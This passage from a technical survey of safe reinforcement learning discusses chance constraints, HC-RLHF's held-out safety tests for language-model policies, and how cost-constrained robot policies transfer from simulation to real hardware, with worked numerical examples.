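$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1} \;\le\; \ell.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average cost has to be three standard deviations below the limit. If costs were normally distributed, 1.28 would be enough, so the steadier estimate requires a much larger margin. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the margin grows to almost ten standard deviations, and there may be no useful policy that far below the limit. In the paper's three test environments, only its method reliably met the chance constraint during training.

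A chance constraint requires the learned cost model to place each response on the correct side of the threshold. CVaR also requires accurate scores for the worst responses, which may be rare in the training data. Calibrating the average score doesn't guarantee either.

### Testing a policy before using it

Instead of trusting the cost measured in training, developers can test the finished policy on new data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (June 2025) builds this into a method called HC-RLHF:

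1. Set aside some prompts that training never uses.
2. Train a candidate policy on the other prompts, under a tightened cost limit.
3. Generate responses to the $m$ reserved prompts and score them with the cost model. Let $\bar C$ be the average score and $s$ the standard deviation.
4. Accept the candidate only if $\bar C + t\,s/\sqrt{m} \le \tau$. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the developer might keep the old model.

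The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for a permitted error rate $\delta$ of 10%. If the average score is approximately normally distributed, a policy whose true average exceeds $\tau$ has at most a probability $\delta$ of passing.

Boundary-hugging makes such a test hard to pass. A candidate whose true average is exactly $\tau$ passes only 10% of the time, because its measured average has to fall at least 1.28 standard errors below $\tau$. More test prompts reduce the margin a candidate needs, but they don't raise this 10% chance.

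Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 16.7, as they did for the model of Liu, Zheng and Sun, and the limit is 0:

| Chance of passing | True average needed, 1,000 prompts | True average needed, 4,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.68 | −0.34 |
| 90% | −1.35 | −0.68 |

HC-RLHF therefore trains under the limit $\bar C + K s \le \tau$, with

$$K = 4\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{m}},$$

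where $B$ is the number of samples in a training batch. The second term alone gives the margin for a 90% chance of passing. The first allows for noise in each batch and for the fact that training picks policies that look good on the training prompts. It can be far larger. With a batch of 128 and the same standard deviation, it would tighten the limit by 7.6, while the second term for 4,000 test prompts adds 0.68.

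In 30 runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 1,000 prompts, HC-RLHF never returned a policy over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of 30 straight successes would be only 4%. But every candidate passed the test, so the tightened limit used in training was solely responsible for this result.

In single runs on a three-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and preferred HC-RLHF's more often for both helpfulness (55% to 30%) and harmlessness (46% to 29%). Safe RLHF wasn't tested with the same tightened limit, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the margin.

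### What a passed test guarantees

The guarantee covers the average learned cost, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. The meaning of the limit is also unclear, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. Whether a policy passes can therefore depend on an arbitrary offset in the scores. The dominance experiments of Chittepu and colleagues use the same kind of cost model, so their shares of "safe" responses also depend on an arbitrary zero point.

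The test also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the reserved set. The researchers acknowledge that prompts change, and that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. Even if prompts don't change, the test can miss rare harms. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to a disastrous response, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it, and the measured standard deviation then won't reflect the danger.

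Testing several candidates also weakens the guarantee. If a developer trains ten candidates that are exactly at the limit and tests each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 65%.

Measuring how often responses are unsafe would avoid some of these problems. If people label 299 responses to randomly chosen prompts and find none unsafe, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 responses, again with none unsafe. Human labels also contain mistakes, but the policy hasn't trained against them.

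## Constrained policies on physical robots

A policy that meets its cost limit in a simulator can exceed it on a real robot, where floors are more slippery, motors respond late and sensors are noisy. A policy whose cost is already at the limit in simulation has no margin for these differences.

Most studies on physical robots use a cost that engineers wrote by hand, such as 1 for each step in which a joint bends too far, so the policy has no learned cost model to exploit. These studies test the effects of errors in the simulator and in the cost critic's predictions. Among the hardware studies below, only *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a robot arm, constrains a cost that a network learned from data.

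### Choosing the multiplier at deployment

The right multiplier depends on the surroundings. A robot trained among a few obstacles may need a larger multiplier in a crowd, and ordinary primal-dual training would have to start again to find it. *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training one policy for many multipliers. The policy receives the multiplier $\lambda$ as an extra input, and each training episode uses a random value of it. Training maximizes $(r - \lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$ at every step, where $r$ is the reward and $c$ the cost.

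After training, the operator names a cost limit and a search finds the multiplier. The search works because the best policy's cost never rises when the multiplier does. Suppose the best policy at $\lambda_1$ has return $R_1$ and cost $C_1$, and the best one at a higher $\lambda_2$ has $R_2$ and $C_2$. Then

$$R_1 - \lambda_1 C_1 \ge R_2 - \lambda_1 C_2, \qquad R_2 - \lambda_2 C_2 \ge R_1 - \lambda_2 C_1.$$

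Adding the two gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(C_1 - C_2) \ge 0$, so $C_2$ is at most $C_1$. A binary search can therefore halve the range of candidate multipliers at each step. For the delivery robot with a limit of 3, a multiplier of 5 is too cautious, giving a cost of 2.5. A multiplier of 2.5 gives a cost of 3.75, which is too high, and the search converges to a multiplier of 4.

The search gets these costs from the cost critic, so an underestimate leads to the same kind of violation as in primal-dual training. Lee and colleagues try to prevent this by adding a loss term that raises the critic's predictions for the policy's own actions.

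The critic also needs states to evaluate, either recorded during training or recently visited by the robot. In simulation, Lee and colleagues trained a robot among eight hazards and tested it among four and twelve. Among twelve, using recent states instead of recorded ones lowered the safety cost by 9% and the reward by 17%. Among four, it raised the reward by 7% and the safety cost by 39%. The robot was appropriately more cautious among more hazards and less cautious among fewer, but in both cases the percentage loss was larger than the gain.

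The physical test used a Jackal, a wheeled robot with a laser scanner, which had to reach a series of goals while avoiding walls, obstacles and pedestrians. All training took place in simulation. The table gives reward and cost:

| Method | Simulation, no pedestrians | Simulation, four pedestrians | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a PI-controlled multiplier | 24.5 / 19.8 | 22.3 / 83.8 | 26.1 / 27.6 |
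| CPO | 22.6 / 18.4 | 20.8 / 81.4 | 22.8 / 27.5 |
| OffTRC, an off-policy trust-region method | 22.9 / 12.0 | 19.8 / 69.8 | 27.4 / 17.6 |
| One policy for many multipliers | 21.0 / 16.1 | 17.9 / 68.4 | 25.0 / 3.7 |

On the real robot, the adjustable policy's cost was about a fifth of the next-lowest, and its reward was 9% below the best competitor's. It had no such lead in simulation. The search may have adapted well to the real room, or the result may be due to chance. The paper gives neither the number of real runs nor the cost limit for the Jackal, so the results show which policy was safer but not whether any policy stayed within a limit.

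An adjustable policy can also be worse than one trained for a single setting. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, had earlier trained a policy that takes the limit as an input. Their four-legged Minitaur robot, tested with this policy only in simulation, had to maintain a required speed at the lowest cost, which was motor power in watts plus a penalty when its legs hit its body. At 0.5 metres per second, the adjustable policy had a cost of 361, compared with 143 for a policy trained only for that speed. At 0.6 metres per second, just outside the training range, the adjustable policy's cost rose to 774 and the robot was too slow.

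### Learning on the robot itself

Training on the hardware avoids simulator errors, but then every violation is real. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, the paper behind SAC-Lagrangian, trained a 7-kilogram Minitaur this way. Their hand-written constraint allows the body to pitch by 15° and roll by 30°. With pitch $p$ and roll $q$, the average of

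$$\min(15° - |p|,\ 30° - |q|)$$

must not be negative. A learned multiplier enforces the constraint. Because it covers only the average, two perfectly level steps cancel one step at a pitch of 45°, which counts −30°.

On flat ground, the robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in an hour and a half. Two of three runs needed no human help, and the third needed two resets because the robot got stuck in a corner. Runs on a soft mattress and on rubber doormats needed 20 to 30 resets, mostly because the training area was smaller.

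These figures are counts of human interventions, not violations. A stand-up routine dealt with falls, and a schedule that alternated walking directions kept the robot inside its area, so the multiplier only partly explains the results. Ha and colleagues compared falls only in simulation, where the constraint reduced them from over 100 to about 40. The best fixed penalty led to even fewer falls, but finding it takes many training runs, which would wear out a physical robot.

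Bohez and colleagues used a physical Sawyer arm, which had to move a cube to a target, with obstacles in the way, while keeping the cube in a camera's view at least 95% of the time. A network supplied a separate multiplier for each state. Training first put all the weight on visibility. After about 200 training steps, the estimated visibility reached the 95% limit and stayed there while the reaching improved over the next 2,300. This looks like boundary-hugging on real hardware, but the curve shows the critic's estimate of visibility, so the actual figure was below 95% if the critic overestimated it.

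The simulated Minitaur's speed swung widely with a single multiplier and stayed closer to the required speed with separate multipliers. The later work on multiplier networks found that they made oscillation worse, so the benefit probably depends on the task and on how the network is trained.

### When the simulated limit doesn't hold

The clearest evidence on transfer comes from *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which used two robots. One was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal past three obstacles. Its cost was the car's kinetic energy whenever it hit an obstacle, plus 1 for each time step outside the arena. The other was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that followed walking commands. Its cost was 1 for each time step in which any joint entered the outermost 25% of its range. Engineers wrote both costs by hand.

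The usual way to prepare a policy for a real robot is *domain randomization*, which trains the policy in many simulators at once, each with slightly different physical properties. These policies stayed within their limits in simulation but far exceeded them on both robots. Each policy had five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

One reason is that the limit applies to the average cost over all the simulators. Suppose the delivery robot's cost is 0.9 times its speed in half of the simulators and 1.1 times its speed in the others. The average cost equals the speed, so the robot drives at 3. If the real floor resembles the second group, the real cost is 3.3. If the range is widened to 0.5 and 1.5, the robot still drives at 3, because the average cost still equals the speed. Similarly, As and colleagues found that widening the range of a simulated car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9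 didn't stop the violations.

Their method, SPiDR, adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost, as Ma and colleagues' CAP does. The penalty grows with the simulators' disagreement about what happens next:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \kappa\, v(s,a).$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the predicted next state, summed over its components. With this penalty, both robots stayed within their limits. The Go1's reward fell about as much on transfer as it did with plain domain randomization. The car's reward was higher than before, because driving more slowly stopped it from overshooting the goal.

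The penalty rests on a bound like the one that Ma and colleagues proved for learned simulators:

$$J_C^{\text{real}} \;\le\; J_C^{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[D].$$

$D$ is the distance between the simulated and the real distribution of next states, and $L$ measures how strongly future cost depends on the state. Nobody knows $D$ or $L$ before deployment, and the guarantee holds only if $\kappa v$ is large enough to cover them.

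In practice, As and colleagues start with a $\kappa$ that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, then lower $\kappa$ in trials on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first deployment is therefore the most cautious, and the tuning trades most of the remaining slack for reward.

Simulators that all leave out the same effect can make the same wrong prediction, just as critics can. The car's training simulators didn't model the interaction between tyres and ground. SPiDR was still the only method to meet the limit in a more detailed simulator that included it. The training simulators' predictions presumably differed for the same kind of driving that tyre slip makes dangerous, but they might not differ where another omitted effect creates the danger.

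Peng and colleagues use a proportional-integral method to limit the probability of failure, and they also build uncertainty into the model they train on. Their mobile robot avoided a moving obstacle that behaved unpredictably and sometimes aggressively. The robot's safety function was also hand-written.

### Why engineers tighten limits by hand

Lowering the training limit changes only one number, which an engineer can choose after a few trials, and it helps whatever the source of the error. The Go1's cost already includes such a margin, since a joint at 80% of its range hasn't reached its mechanical stop.

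The drawback is that a lower limit doesn't say where to be careful. Suppose the delivery robot spends half its time on carpet and half on wet tiles. The simulator's cost equals the speed on both surfaces, but the real cost on tiles is 1.5 times the speed. The average real cost must be at most 3:

| Training | Speed on carpet | Speed on tiles | Real cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 21 |
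| Limit lowered to 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3 | 18.24 |
| Cost raised on tiles only | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18.5 |

Both margins restore safety, and the targeted one earns slightly more reward. If the real cost on tiles were three times the speed, the difference would be much larger, with rewards of 12.75 for the best lowered limit and 15.2 for the targeted margin. Uncertainty-based margins are therefore most useful when the simulator is reliable in some places and poor in others, and when its uncertainty distinguishes between them.

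As and colleagues directly compared fixed safety margins with SPiDR's uncertainty-based margin, a comparison most studies of pessimistic costs lack. For the fixed margins, they trained race-car policies with the cost limit lowered to 7.5 and to 0. Both reduced violations on the real car, but only SPiDR met the original limit. With a training limit of 0, the algorithm didn't converge to a policy that satisfied the constraint, so part of the failure comes from training rather than from using a fixed margin. The result favours uncertainty-based margins, but it comes from two fixed-margin settings on one robot.

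Barrier penalties also leave a margin. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used a logarithmic barrier instead of a multiplier to train walking robots under eleven hand-written constraints. During training, they also randomized friction, sensor noise and control delay. They then recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking with Raibo, a four-legged robot. The costs are the average share of joints outside their permitted range:

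| Quantity | Limit | Simulation | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint velocity | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The torque cost doubled but still reached only 8% of its limit. The other two costs fell. The terrain differed, and the network on the robot was a copy trained to imitate the original using only on-board sensors, so these changes don't measure the simulator's error precisely.

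Kim and colleagues compared the barrier method with P3O only in simulation. P3O applies no penalty inside the limit, and its joint-angle cost ended exactly at the limit of 0.025. Three other costs also ended at their limits. P3O earned less reward than the barrier method, so keeping a margin didn't mean earning less reward here. With a gentler barrier, the policy left more room but followed commands less well. With a steeper one, unwanted body motion reached 0.45, over its limit of 0.35. The study has no outdoor measurements for P3O, so although it shows that a policy with slack transferred safely, it doesn't show that one without slack would have failed.

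### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Because the robot may encounter almost any object, engineers can't easily write down a cost for everything that could go wrong. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that learning from physical trials is expensive and risky.

SafeVLA, a 2025 method, fine-tunes these models under a limit on expected cost. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this makes safety a soft objective, because nothing enforces the limit while the robot is running. It proposes an extra layer that constrains the model's actions without retraining. *SafeDojo* counters that such filters need precise geometry and camera calibration, which are impractical in open environments.

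*ShieldVLA* (2026) keeps constrained training but trains its critic to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state. The policy then learns to maximize reward where the robot can stay safe and to recover when it is near unsafe states. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores, so the cost is learned. On five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, presumably simulated, cumulative cost was on average 57% lower than with SafeVLA, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

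*SafeDojo* trains its policy inside a video world model, which predicts what the camera will see after each action. One network scores progress on the task. Another, the safety head, predicts the probability that the arm touches an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the limit on this cost is 0.2. The multiplier is updated with a step size of 0.05. Training uses GRPO and standardizes reward and cost separately, as Girgis and colleagues recommend.

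Even with a perfect safety head, this limit would allow collisions. An attempt with three certain contacts and no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, which is within the limit. The multiplier also reacts slowly. Even if every attempt had the highest possible cost of 1, the multiplier would rise by only 0.04 per update and take 25 updates to get from 0 to 1.

In simulation, when obstacles stood near the target as in training, *SafeDojo* had a collision-free success rate 8.25 percentage points higher than the best competitor's. When obstacles were farther from the target but in the arm's path, it did only about as well as the strongest method without a world model. On a physical Franka arm, it had the highest average collision-free success rate across five tasks.

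This is encouraging for learned costs, but collision-free success doesn't show how closely the predicted contacts matched the real ones. All the collision examples came from simulation. For the real arm, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe ones. If a real hazard looks unlike the simulated collisions, the safety head may fail to detect it at all, as in Shmueli and Shperberg's counterexample, where no multiplier helps.
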